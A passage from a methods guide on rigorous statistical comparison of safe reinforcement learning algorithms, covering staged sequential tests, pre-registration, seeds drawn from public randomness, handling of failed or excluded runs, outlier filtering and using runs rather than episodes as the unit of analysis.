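Another candidate is STEP, a sequential test for outcomes that are either success or failure. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to compare two trained robot policies. After each pair of trials, the number of successes so far determines whether to conclude that one policy is better or to run another pair, up to a maximum set in advance. STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. Each trial evaluates a fixed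 policy, but the mathematics should also work for training runs on independent fresh seeds, with a safe run counted as a success.

Staged plans can also support a claim about one method, for example that fewer than 5 per cent of its runs are unsafe. Requiring no unsafe runs out of 59, or at most one out of 93, keeps the probability of a false claim below 5 per cent if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Starting with the 59-run plan and extending it to 93 after one unsafe run raises that probability to 7.5 per cent if the true unsafe share is exactly 5 per cent.

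A valid plan sets both stages beforehand. For example, a researcher trains 72 runs and makes the claim if all are safe. If exactly one is unsafe, the researcher trains 26 more and makes the claim only if all of those are safe. The study stops at the second unsafe run. The probability of a false claim is about 2.5 per cent at each stage, and the total is just under 5 per cent. A method with a true unsafe share of 1 per cent would pass 76 per cent of the time under either this plan or the fixed plan of 93 runs. If both plans stop at the second unsafe run, this method would need about 76 runs on average under the staged plan and 85 under the fixed one.

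For experiments on a physical robot, the plan would also need a stopping rule for harm during training, because waiting for a statistically significant difference could lead to more injuries or broken parts.

### Runs added at a reviewer's request

Reviewers often ask for more seeds after a study is finished, when it is too late to plan a second look. If the paper has already claimed significance at the 0.05 level, the first test has used the whole error allowance, and a stricter threshold for the combined runs cannot restore it. A cleaner solution is to fix the number of extra runs, train every method on fresh seeds and test the new runs alone at the 0.05 level. The false positive rate of that test is 5 per cent whatever the earlier results were. The combined average is still worth reporting as a description, but not as the main test.

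Researchers may also add runs on their own initiative. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, first compared their method with others using three seeds. To check that the differences were not due to seed noise, they ran five methods on six more seeds in each of four environments, then analysed all nine seeds together. They describe the extra runs clearly but report no correction for analysing the results a second time. They also don't say whether a reviewer requested the runs.

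Pooling the original runs with new ones keeps any luck from the original runs in the result. If the first three seeds exaggerated a method's average reward by 9 points, the ordinary average of all nine seeds would still be about 3 points too high. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the interquartile mean, so the exact effect would differ. They report that their method was significantly better than every baseline in at least one round of training in three of the four environments. Checking several rounds gives each comparison more than one chance to reach significance, although their method's score was at least as high as every baseline's from the second round onwards.

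A paper with added runs should state how many came before and after the first analysis, who decided to add them and why, and what the results were at each stage. If the difference between methods is much smaller in the new runs than in the original ones, readers need to see both figures, because the combined average would hide the change.

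## Registering the plan before the runs start

The safeguards in the previous sections work only if researchers choose the primary outcome, the cost limit, the number of runs and any interim looks before they see confirmatory results. Readers usually can't tell from a finished paper whether this happened, but pre-registration lets them check. Before the confirmatory runs start, researchers deposit their hypotheses, outcomes, planned runs and analysis in a dated record that they can't quietly change later.

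### How choices made afterwards distort a comparison

After seeing the results, researchers can report mean cost instead of a disappointing share of safe runs, blame a bad run on the hardware and drop it, or replace a t-test with a bootstrap. Each choice can look reasonable, and people often make them without intending to deceive.

Dropping tasks alone can create a false result. Suppose two methods are equally good on eight tasks, and a researcher combines the standardised differences from all eight into one test. The chance of a significant win for the researcher's own method is 2.5 per cent. If the researcher first drops the three tasks on which that method did worst, the chance rises to about 20 per cent. With a registered task list, readers could see that three tasks are missing.

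Registration also reveals that a study exists. Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, cite an analysis suggesting that results significant at the 5 per cent level are 30 times as likely to be published as other results. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a textbook chapter, points out that without a registry nobody would know about the trials that are never published. Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, for example if they find a better analysis, but they have to say so.

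### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8 per cent) did. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, opened in 2000. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered there before publication.

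One explanation is that the earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers in those later trials had been able to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials, close to the earlier rate.

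Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't show that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so we can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care was improving, which left new treatments less room to help. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. A switch to tougher comparisons probably doesn't explain the fall, because the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60 per cent before 2000 and 64 per cent after).

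The trials' primary outcomes also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an indirect measure, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later trials. The rest counted deaths, heart attacks or other clinical events. Preventing deaths is harder than lowering blood pressure, so this change could explain part of the fall. But even among the trials that counted clinical events, the share that found a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

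The later trials also may not have registered before they began. Eighteen of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist, so many of them probably registered after enrolling patients. Only one of these 18 found a benefit. If registration caused the fall, a public commitment made partway through a trial must have been enough to cause it.

### Registered outcomes that changed anyway

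Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether published trials reported the outcomes specified in advance. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they compared the published outcomes with the protocol (the trial's written plan) or, if no early protocol was public, with the registry entry from before the trial began. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported.

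Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent) had at least one discrepancy. The trials specified 97 primary outcomes, and the papers reported 76 per cent of them correctly as primary and left out 20 per cent. They also left out 45 per cent of the 818 secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying so.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that outcomes specified in advance can turn out to be poor choices. This does not excuse the discrepancies, because the researchers only had to declare the change in their paper. The editors also objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date. This objection is fairer, since only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol before they started, although researchers who write vague entries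 are also at fault.

The project shows that registration doesn't stop researchers from changing outcomes. Without a comparison group of unregistered trials, it can't show whether registration makes such changes less common. The 87 per cent figure also includes minor discrepancies, such as one missing secondary outcome, and Goldacre and colleagues did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better. Eight studies in a review they cite had examined this, and switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

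Checking one trial took between one and seven hours, so few readers or reviewers will do it. A plan for a benchmark comparison should therefore be short, with entries that readers can check against the paper line by line.

### A one-page plan

In *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) list 34 items that every trial protocol should cover. They based the list on a literature review, a survey of 317 people and a meeting of 30 experts. The list represents expert agreement, and they did not test whether following it leads to better trials.

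The items on consent, confidentiality, care after the trial and random allocation do not apply to simulations, but most of the others do. For the safe-run share, for example, the item on outcomes requires the variable measured (episodic cost), the form in which it enters the analysis (whether its average is within the limit), the way the results are combined (as a proportion of runs) and the time point (the end of training).

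The plan below adapts the checklist to an invented comparison between a new method, B, and an existing method, A. Nobody has tested this template in practice.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | B has a higher safe-run share than A on Reacher Reach, Level 1 |
| Methods and code | Exact code version and configuration file for each method, library versions, type of processor, 500 million training steps |
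| Tuning | 20 settings per method, each on seeds 0, 1 and 2; tuning is complete and the settings are frozen |
| Task and cost limit | Reacher Reach, Level 1, with d = 25; chosen because unconstrained training exceeded this limit on the tuning seeds |
| Primary outcome | Safe-run share; a run is safe if its final policy's undiscounted cost averages at most 25 over 1,280 evaluation episodes |
| Secondary outcomes | Final reward, final mean cost, cost rate during training |
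| Number of runs | 90 per method, for 80 per cent power if the true shares are 80 and 95 per cent; no interim looks |
| Seed list | Calculated from a public random number that appears the day after the deposit |
| Failures | A numerical breakdown counts as not safe; after a power cut or disk fault, repeat the run with the same seed and record the cause |
| Analysis | Two-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5 per cent level on all 180 runs, using the deposited script |
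| Decision rule | Claim that B is safer only if p is below 0.05 and B's share is higher; if B's mean reward is more than 10 per cent below A's, say so in the same sentence; otherwise report that the study did not show B to be safer |
| Interests and changes | B's inventors are running the study; they will date and report every change to the plan |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the unsafe runs between the two methods at least this unevenly. The formula in the section on run numbers gives 73 runs per method for these shares, but the exact test is more conservative and needs about 88. If each run takes 13 minutes, as PPO does on this task in CRAX, all 180 runs take 39 hours on one processor.

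Researchers can test the analysis script on their tuning runs before they deposit the plan. If the script crashes on a missing value, or a run fits none of the categories, they can still fix the plan. The checklist from Chan and colleagues also has an item on who will be unaware of each participant's treatment. In a benchmark study, the person who decides whether a hardware fault ended a run should not know which method the run used.

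### Registration in machine learning

Registered reports are a stricter form of pre-registration, in which a journal reviews the question, methods and analysis plan before the researchers collect data. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. A second review checks only that the researchers followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. According to *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, the format is increasingly popular in psychology, but many journal editors have resisted it, partly because it means extra work. NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021 tried a similar approach in machine learning, with reviewers judging proposals before researchers ran the experiments.

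Early review of a benchmark comparison would let reviewers ask for more seeds before the runs start, when adding them can't distort the error rate. But researchers who could finish their runs in two days may have to wait weeks or months for the reviews.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used ordinary pre-registration for a reinforcement learning study that examined a kind of reward tampering and did not compare safe methods. PPO agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had simulated needs that grew over time, and they earned extra reward for relieving them. In some versions, a single action reset all the needs. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

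After one exploratory round, Metoyer ran four rounds of experiments with predictions written in advance. From the third round on, each plan also included the tests, the scoring scripts and the results that would count as a hit. Metoyer then recorded the plan file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character would change the hash.

Metoyer reports all 94 registered predictions and tests, grouped into 23 hypotheses. Nine of the hypotheses were not supported. For example, Metoyer expected that with a penalty of 0.1 per reset, 17 of 20 agents would still reset regularly and only 3 would solve the task. Only 7 still reset regularly, and all 20 solved the task. Metoyer also expected agents in a second environment to collect reward by picking up the key repeatedly, as some had in the first. By the end of training, only one of 80 agents still averaged more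 than five pick-ups per episode, and that agent also solved the task. Metoyer dropped this claim from the paper's title.

The paper also lists 13 corrections, some of which involve problems that registration can't prevent, such as a poor measure. One rule classified agents as exploiting the reward if they repeated certain actions more than five times per episode, but some agents that had learned nothing also passed this threshold because their episodes were long. Registration also wouldn't prevent researchers from comparing safety methods on a task where even unconstrained PPO stays within the limit.

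Metoyer concedes that readers can check that each released plan matches its hash, but not when the plan was written, because the hashes stayed with the project's own files and no outside service recorded them. By Metoyer's account, the three hashed plans were complete within about 13 hours of one another, and all four registered rounds, about 775 training runs, took 12.8 hours on one computer. The many failed predictions suggest that Metoyer wrote the plans before the runs, but a dishonest researcher could have finished all the runs overnight and written the plans the next morning.

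### Ruling out secret runs

An outside timestamp would have established the date of each plan. The Open Science Framework, a public repository, dates each deposit and can keep it private for a while, so researchers don't have to reveal their ideas to competitors. The plan also has to be deposited before the runs start. Duflo and colleagues report that by January 2020 the American Economic Association's registry contained 3,165 trials, of which only 1,153 had been registered before they began.

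A timestamp shows that a plan existed on a certain date, but it doesn't rule out earlier runs. A researcher could secretly run the whole comparison 20 times, with a different seed list each time, and then register the list that gave the best result. If the two methods are equally good, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 comparisons would show a significant win for the researcher's own method. With 20 runs per method on Reacher Reach, all 20 comparisons would take about a week on one processor.

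Drawing the seeds after the deposit prevents this:

1. The plan names a public source of random numbers and a time after the deposit. The source could be a national lottery or a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals.
2. The plan gives a formula for turning that number into a seed for every run.
3. When the number appears, the researchers calculate the seeds and start the runs.

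Earlier runs can't have used these seeds except by coincidence, because nobody knew them yet. Secret runs may still influence which hypothesis the researchers register, but they don't raise the false positive rate of the registered test, because if the methods are equally good, a lucky result in the secret runs has no effect on the new ones. Secret runs can also help researchers find a task on which their method really is better. Their result might not hold on other tasks, so the plan should explain how they chose the tasks.

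Registering a plan doesn't prevent all cheating. Two runs from the same seed can differ slightly on parallel hardware, so a researcher could repeat an unlucky run until it ends well. A researcher could also register several plans and reveal only the successful one, because registrations outside clinical trials don't always have to become public.

Another laboratory or the benchmark's organisers could prevent most of this by doing the final runs themselves. They would receive the frozen code, calculate the seeds, train the policies and publish every result. They would need a matching software setup, and they might have trouble telling a failed run from a faulty installation. For most papers, an outside timestamp and seeds drawn after the deposit are probably enough. Independent runs are more worthwhile when a company wants to use the result as evidence that a robot is safe.

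### Exploration and the cost of planning

Researchers need to register a plan only for the confirmatory stage, after they have frozen the code and settings. Most of the work on a new method is exploration, in which they change the algorithm, try it on a few tasks and change it again, so a plan written at the start would soon be out of date.

*Pre-registration and Registered Reports* also encourages unplanned analyses of the final data, as long as researchers label them as exploratory. Researchers can then test any interesting pattern in a new study, which in simulation can often begin the same day on fresh seeds. Metoyer did something similar, using surprises from one round to form predictions for the next. One of Metoyer's main results is that solving the task would have earned the agents more reward than tampering alone. This result comes mostly from calculations made after all the experiments,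 and Metoyer labels those calculations as unregistered.

Detailed plans can also take a lot of work. Duflo and colleagues, economists who were early users of such plans for field experiments, looked at 25 chosen at random and found that they ranged from one to 30 pages. They warn that researchers who try to plan for every possibility may neglect more urgent work, such as testing a survey, or give up on a promising experiment. They think a basic registry entry listing the study's aims, main outcomes, expected sample size and end date is often enough.

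They do see a case for more detail when researchers could measure the outcome in several ways, when differences between subgroups matter, or when someone involved has a stake in the result. Comparisons of safe methods often meet all three conditions, because there are several ways to measure safety, results differ between tasks, and a method's inventors often run the comparison themselves.

Planning is easier for a simulation than for a field experiment. A field experiment with a government partner may take years, during which the partner's policies can change or participants can drop out. A simulator stays the same if researchers keep the same version, and they know before the runs start which data they will collect. Experiments on physical robots are less predictable because parts wear out and sensors fail.

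Duflo and colleagues also worry that reviewers will dismiss every analysis that was not in the plan. They suggest that researchers publish a short separate report that gives the results of each planned analysis and explains any they could not carry out. Researchers could then leave minor planned analyses out of the paper and explore unexpected findings in it. In a benchmark comparison, the deposited script could produce most of this report automatically.

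## Accounting for every run that was started

A registered plan fixes the number of runs, but some of them will not end as planned. Researchers then have to decide whether the results should include runs that crashed or in which the agent learned nothing. The table lists what can happen to a run and why the method often contributes to the outcome.

| What happens | Common cause | How the method can affect it |
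|---|---|---|
| The run completes | Nothing went wrong | The final policy can still be unsafe |
| It crashes | Power cut, full disk, too little memory | A method that stores more experience runs out of memory more often |
| It diverges | The network's weights grow until they overflow | Large learning steps or a fast-rising penalty λ make this more likely |
| It never learns | The policy stands still or falls over at once | A strong penalty on cost can discourage exploration |
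| Someone stops it | A time limit, or a learning curve that looks bad | Slow methods reach the time limit more often |
| Someone reruns it | A machine fault, or a disappointing result | A method with more bad runs gets more second chances |

A method can cause its own failures, as did one of the safeguards that Walter and colleagues tested. Boundary projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. On the pendulum task, it left two runs in ten stuck, compared with one in ten without a safeguard. The pendulum's action is a single number, so projection turns a whole range of unsafe actions into the same safe action. Small changes to the policy's choice within that range then have no effect, so the learning algorithm gets no signal about how to improve the policy.

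Even a time limit can affect some methods more than others. With the same learning algorithm, training on the pendulum took about five times as long with boundary projection and nearly ten times as long with another safeguard. A computing cluster that stops every job after 24 hours could cut off the safeguarded runs and let all the others finish.

### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

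Clinical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug or leave a trial. In an intention-to-treat analysis, they count every participant in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment the participant went on to take. ICH connects this rule with the effect of a treatment policy, which includes what happens when patients don't comply. A per-protocol analysis covers only participants who followed the plan, for example by completing a minimum amount of treatment and having a final measurement.

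TGA's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2024), the Australian medicines regulator's copy of the E9 guideline, recommends the more inclusive analysis as the main one in trials that aim to show a treatment is better. It also recommends adding a per-protocol analysis in most confirmatory trials, but warns that this analysis can be severely biased because following the protocol may be related to both the treatment and the outcome. Permutt (2025), in slides that give personal views, not those of the US Food and Drug Administration, calls the per-protocol set "not useful".

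In a benchmark comparison, an intention-to-treat analysis includes every started run in its method's results. A per-protocol analysis includes only the runs that trained to the end and produced a final policy. There is a reasonable argument for reporting both, because a user whose training run overflows can see that it failed and start another. The failure wastes computing time but puts nobody at risk. The share of completed runs that were safe is useful to that user, provided the failure rate is reported beside it.

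Counting every run can make two methods look more alike, so it is not always the cautious choice. Suppose that 90 per cent of one method's completed runs and 70 per cent of another's are safe, and that a simulator bug makes half of each method's runs fail. If the failures count as not safe, the shares fall to 45 and 35 per cent, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to 10. This makes it harder to claim that one method is safer but easier to claim that the two are about equally safe. TGA gives a similar warning about trials that aim to show equivalence. A claim of equal safety therefore needs two analyses, one of every run and one of completed runs only.

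### Machine faults and failures of the method

A power cut says nothing about a method, so researchers can repeat the interrupted run. The difficulty is to stop "machine fault" from becoming an excuse for any bad result. TGA lists four conditions under which trial researchers can exclude ineligible patients without introducing bias. With some adaptation, they make a good rule for reruns:

- The cause lies outside the training program, such as a power cut or a broken disk.
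- The computer's own logs identify the fault, so nobody has to judge from the learning curve.
- Someone checks the logs of every run equally carefully, including the runs that went well.
- Researchers repeat every affected run, including any that gave a good result.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If a researcher investigates a bad run and finds a faulty graphics card, they need to repeat every run on that card.

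The rerun should use the same seed, because a new seed gives the method another chance to produce a safe run. Suppose a method's true safe-run share is 80 per cent, and a researcher finds an excuse to replace each unsafe run once with a run on a new seed. The reported share will average 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 96 per cent. Reusing the seed also helps to diagnose the problem, because if the run fails again at the same step, the cause is probably in the method or its code.

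A crash from running out of memory is a borderline case, because the method may need too much memory or another program may have been using the machine. Researchers can settle this in the plan by giving each run a fixed amount of memory and counting any run that exceeds it as a failure. A job that stops before its first training step is also borderline, but researchers can restart it without counting a failure if the cause could not depend on the method, for example if the cluster lost the job while it was waiting in a queue.

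### How selection improves the numbers

Suppose a researcher trains ten runs and reports the five with the highest reward. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the five highest of ten lie on average 1.54σ, 1.00σ, 0.66σ, 0.38σ and 0.12σ above the true mean. Their average is therefore

(1.54 + 1.00 + 0.66 + 0.38 + 0.12) σ / 5 = 0.74σ

above it, although the method has not improved at all. A method with a true mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 would appear to score about 57. The chosen five are also more alike than ordinary runs, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6σ, so the reported interval is too narrow. By a rough calculation, a t-test against five unselected runs of an equally good rival would declare the selected method significantly better about one time in five, when it should do so one time in 40. Henderson and colleagues noted that choosing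 the best few runs was "not uncommon" in the papers of their time.

Reporting only selected runs can also make a method look safer. In the invented data from the section on outcomes, method A's ten runs have a mean cost of 24.0 and a mean reward of 32.0. The five runs with the lowest cost have a mean cost of 14.8, and their mean reward is only slightly lower, at 31.0.

A more plausible-sounding version is to drop A's two unsafe runs, with costs of 41 and 68, on the grounds that they "diverged". A's mean cost then falls from 24.0 to 16.4, and its safe runs go from 8 of 10 to 8 of 8. Its mean reward falls only to 30.5, still above method B's 27.6. A now has a lower mean cost than B as well as more reward, and appears just as likely to produce a safe policy. Dropping the two runs also lowers the 95 per cent upper bound on A's share of unsafe runs from 51 per cent to 31 per cent.

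Both runs finished training and produced a policy that someone could have deployed, so they were failures of safety rather than training. The definition of divergence must therefore not depend on the final cost. One workable definition is that a network weight or loss became infinite or undefined, because a program can check this without knowing how safe the policy was.

### Removing extreme episodes

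Researchers can also remove data from within runs. The *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning methods, compares several of these methods on four tasks with five seeds each, and plots episode reward and cost during training. According to the captions, the plots leave out data points beyond three standard deviations.

Removing episodes whose cost is more than three standard deviations from the mean is a common way to tidy a plot, but it suits safety data badly. If 49 episodes in 50 have a cost of 20 and the other has a cost of 200, the mean is 23.6 and the standard deviation is about 25. The filter then removes every episode with a cost above about 99, which includes all the bad ones, and the mean falls to 20. If one episode in eight has a cost of 200, the standard deviation is so large that the filter removes nothing. When costs take only two values, the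 filter removes the higher one whenever it occurs in fewer than one episode in ten, however high it is. The filter therefore gives the greatest unfair advantage to a method that is usually safe but occasionally disastrous.

The case study judges stability partly by "extremes", the largest violations of the cost limit, and concludes that PPO-Lagrangian has larger extremes than the other methods. That may well be true, but filtered plots cannot show how bad the worst episodes were. OmniSafe discloses the filter, which removes single episodes, not whole runs. A three-standard-deviation rule could not remove one run out of five, because no value among five can be more than 1.8 sample standard deviations from their mean.

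For outliers that the plan did not foresee, TGA recommends doing one analysis with the actual values and at least one other that removes or reduces the outliers' effect, then discussing any difference between their results. A safety comparison should present the analysis that includes all the episodes first.

### Leaving out runs that get stuck

Walter and colleagues ran ten seeds per method and left runs that did not converge out of their averages of reward and training time, but they printed the number of these runs beside each average. On the pendulum task, their main learning algorithm, SHAC, had an average reward of −8 without a safeguard and with each of two safeguards, boundary projection and a ray mask. These averages left out one of the ten runs without a safeguard, two with boundary projection and none with the ray mask.

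Exclusion may also have changed a ranking. In a task about managing a household's energy, where returns closer to zero are better, PPO averaged −2,739 without a safeguard and SAC averaged −5,225. PPO's average leaves out two stuck runs, while the results table lists none for SAC. We can calculate how bad the missing runs would have to be to reverse the order. PPO's average over ten runs equals SAC's if the two stuck runs average x, where

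(8 × −2,739 + 2x) / 10 = −5,225

which gives x of about −15,200. Other methods had much worse averages on this task, including −114,164 for SHAC, so stuck PPO runs could easily have scored below −15,200. SAC may therefore be the better choice for someone who can train only once.

How poor a run has to be to count as stuck is also unclear. PPO averaged −596 on the pendulum without a safeguard, far worse than SHAC's −8, yet none of its runs was counted as stuck. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting a minimum reward in the plan.

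### Runs that never reach the goal

Some outcomes can be measured only for successful runs. Daneshmand and colleagues counted how many times a simulated robot fell before its reward reached a success threshold. If a run uses up its training budget without reaching the threshold, we know only that the count would have been at least the number of falls so far. Statisticians call such a value right-censored. Another example is the survival time of a patient who is still alive at the end of a five-year trial, which is known only to exceed five years.

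An average over successful runs discards the information in censored runs. Suppose a method's ten runs reach the bar after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 falls, an average of 55. A worse method behaves identically except that it stops improving after 40 falls, so only four of its runs succeed, with an average of 25 falls. Because the comparison selects runs by their results, the worse method looks more than twice as safe, although it does no better on any run.

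Daneshmand and colleagues kept every run and reported how many reached the bar. On HalfCheetah, 3 of 10 runs of their method reached it, compared with 5 of 10 for a version of an earlier method, Safe Legged. The three successful runs had between 11 and 47 falls, and the five had between 80 and 698. If the eight runs were interchangeable, the probability that all three would have fewer falls than all five would be 1 in 56. But the runs are not interchangeable, because each method's successful runs may be the ones for which the task was easiest, so Daneshmand and colleagues don't present this result as a headline claim.

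Total falls during training are stronger evidence here because they cover all ten runs of each method. The averages were 15 for their method and 1,135 for Safe Legged. Total falls also need to be reported with a measure of reward. In two variants that trained badly, most HalfCheetah policies collapsed and barely moved, so a low number of falls could mean that the robot was doing nothing. Daneshmand and colleagues decided against scoring an unsuccessful run by its total falls because a policy that never moved would have ranked as the safest.

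Standard methods for censored data, such as the Kaplan–Meier curve used for survival times, don't fully solve the problem. They assume that a censored run had the same prospects as the runs that continued past that point. That assumption is doubtful here because the budget is measured in training steps and the outcome in falls, so runs that fall less often are censored at lower fall counts. The number of successful runs and the total falls across all runs are easier to interpret.

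The number of successful runs also depends on how success is defined. Daneshmand and colleagues counted a run as successful only if its average reward reached the threshold and stayed there for a set period. By this rule, PPO succeeded in 5 of 10 runs on the Go1 robot. It would have succeeded in all 10 if reaching the threshold once had been enough.

### A flow diagram and a sensitivity analysis

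Reports of clinical trials usually include a diagram of what happened to every participant, as the CONSORT reporting guideline asks. The same diagram for a benchmark takes a few lines. This invented example is for method C, with 60 planned runs:

```
Planned runs (one seed each)              60
     |
Started                                   60
     |
     |-- Trained to the end               56
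     |       |-- within the cost limit    49
     |       |-- above the cost limit      7
     |
     |-- Failed                            4
     |       |-- weights overflowed        3
     |       |-- reached the time limit    1
     |
Analysed                                  60
     (49 safe, 11 not safe)

Machine faults, rerun on the same seed     3
     (2 power cuts, 1 full disk)
```

The three reruns don't add to the total, because each one replaces an interrupted attempt on the same seed. Tuning runs need a separate line with their own total.

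The main analysis counts the four failed runs as not safe, following the rule in the section on outcomes. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose that all 60 runs of a rival method, D, finished training and 58 were safe. The table gives p-values from Fisher's exact test.

| Treatment of C's four failed runs | C's safe runs | D's safe runs | p |
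|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not safe (main analysis) | 49 of 60 (82%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 0.016 |
| Leave out | 49 of 56 (88%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 0.087 |
| Count as safe | 53 of 60 (88%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 0.16 |

The difference is significant only when failed runs count against C. The researcher can claim that D produces a safe policy in a larger share of started runs, since that was the registered outcome. The results do not show that D's completed policies are safer than C's, and the paper should make this distinction.

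Reward and mean cost are harder to handle because a run without a final policy has no natural value for either. One option is to give it the reward of an untrained policy. Another is to test the last policy saved before the failure, although that policy's cost may be misleadingly low. A third is to calculate a tipping point, as in the PPO and SAC example above, and judge whether the missing runs could plausibly have been that bad. TGA notes that no single method of handling missing values works everywhere, and that testing other choices matters most when many values are missing.

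### Releasing the results of every run

A table with one row per run lets readers check the diagram and try their own analysis. These rows are invented:

| Seed | Status | Steps (millions) | Final reward | Final cost | Safe | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | Completed | 500 | 31.4 | 18.2 | Yes | 0 |
| 4102 | Completed | 500 | 29.8 | 22.7 | Yes | 1 (power cut) |
| 4103 | Weights overflowed | 212 | Missing | Missing | No | 0 |
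| 4104 | Completed | 500 | 36.0 | 41.3 | No | 0 |

The full file also needs columns for the method, the task, the code version and the number of evaluation episodes. TGA requires trial records to distinguish a missing value from zero. This is especially important for cost, because a crashed run will look perfectly safe if a script records its cost as 0.

Researchers should release each run's configuration file and logs with the table. The logs should include reward and cost throughout training, any error messages and the computer's record of why the program ended. Saved final policies are also useful because others can test them on more episodes or against a different cost limit without retraining.

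The launch script can add each row when a run starts, with the status "started", and fill in the rest when the run ends. A run that disappears still leaves an unfinished row. If the seeds came from a public random number, as described in the section on registration, readers can calculate the full list and check that every seed has a row.

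## Estimating reward and cost from the runs

Once every run has a row in the results table, researchers can estimate each method's reward and cost and calculate how much chance could have affected those estimates. Each run contributes one value, so three runs with 20 evaluation episodes each are three observations of a method, not 60.

### Counting runs instead of episodes

In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added an early warning to PPO-Lagrangian. A model that matches images with text compares the view from a simulated car with descriptions of danger, and a close match raises the penalty λ before any collision. They compared this method with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and called an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit of 25.

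On MetaDrive's easy level, PPO-Lagrangian was trained three times and each policy was tested on 20 episodes. The three policies had catastrophes in 15, 35 and 40 per cent of their episodes, or 18 of the 60 in total. If the 60 episodes were independent observations of the method, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its catastrophe rate would be about 19 to 43 per cent. A t interval based on the three runs' rates goes from −3 to 63 per cent. The t interval fits poorly here because a rate can't be negative, but its width fairly reflects how imprecise an estimate from three runs is.

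Each method was trained five times on the medium level. The table gives the percentage of each policy's 20 episodes that ended in a catastrophe.

| Training seed | PPO-Lagrangian | With early warning |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 25 | 15 |
| 123 | 45 | 25 |
| 456 | 60 | 40 |
| 789 | 60 | 15 |
| 2024 | 15 | 35 |
| Average | 41 | 26 |

Tetteh and Fleming report a change of −15 points, with an interval of −26 to −5, as their strongest evidence that the method works in a new environment. According to their appendix, they resampled "the per-episode held-out returns and costs", so they treated the 100 episodes per method as the sample. Resampling the episodes independently would give an interval of about −28 to −2. Theirs is slightly narrower, perhaps because they matched episodes from the same traffic scenario.

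Episodes from the same policy are not independent observations of the method. If PPO-Lagrangian's five policies were equally dangerous, chance would give their catastrophe rates a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual standard deviation is 20, so some policies are more dangerous than others. An interval for the difference between the methods, based on five runs of each, goes from −40 to +10 points. Bootstrapping whole runs gives roughly −33 to +3, and a one-sided permutation test on the ten rates gives p = 0.12. The early warning may well reduce catastrophes, but these runs do not establish that it does.

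The published interval does address the narrower question of whether these five policies would have fewer catastrophes than the other five in further episodes, which might matter to someone who plans to install one of these policies. Even for this purpose, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of episodes, because all ten policies drove the same 20 scenarios.

Tetteh and Fleming did use runs as the unit of analysis on their main task, a simulated racetrack, where they applied permutation tests to one value per run. They note that with five runs in one group and three in the other, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/56, or 0.018.

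Researchers can still use all the episodes if they resample by run. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* does this with 50 runs per method and 50 test episodes per run. In one task, an agent can cure a simulated patient by visiting certain sites in the right order. Ordinary Q-learning, which had no memory of earlier visits, started the recovery in 42.2 per cent of its 2,500 test episodes. Treating those episodes as independent would give a margin of about 2 points either way, but the paper resamples the 50 runs to get its interval.

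It also reports that half of the 50 Q-learning runs started the recovery in most of their episodes, while 16 did so in 15 per cent or fewer. The pooled figure of 42.2 per cent does not show this split, which matters to anyone who can train only once.

### What the number after ± means

Papers often print results as an average, a ± sign and another number, which can be any of three quantities. For method A in the invented example from the section on outcomes, the mean cost of ten runs is 24.0, and all of these are correct:

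- 24.0 ± 17.4, where 17.4 is the standard deviation, a measure of how much single runs differ from one another
- 24.0 ± 5.5, where 5.5 is the standard error, the standard deviation divided by √10, which measures how much the average would vary if someone repeated the study
- 24.0 ± 12.5, where 12.5 is half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval

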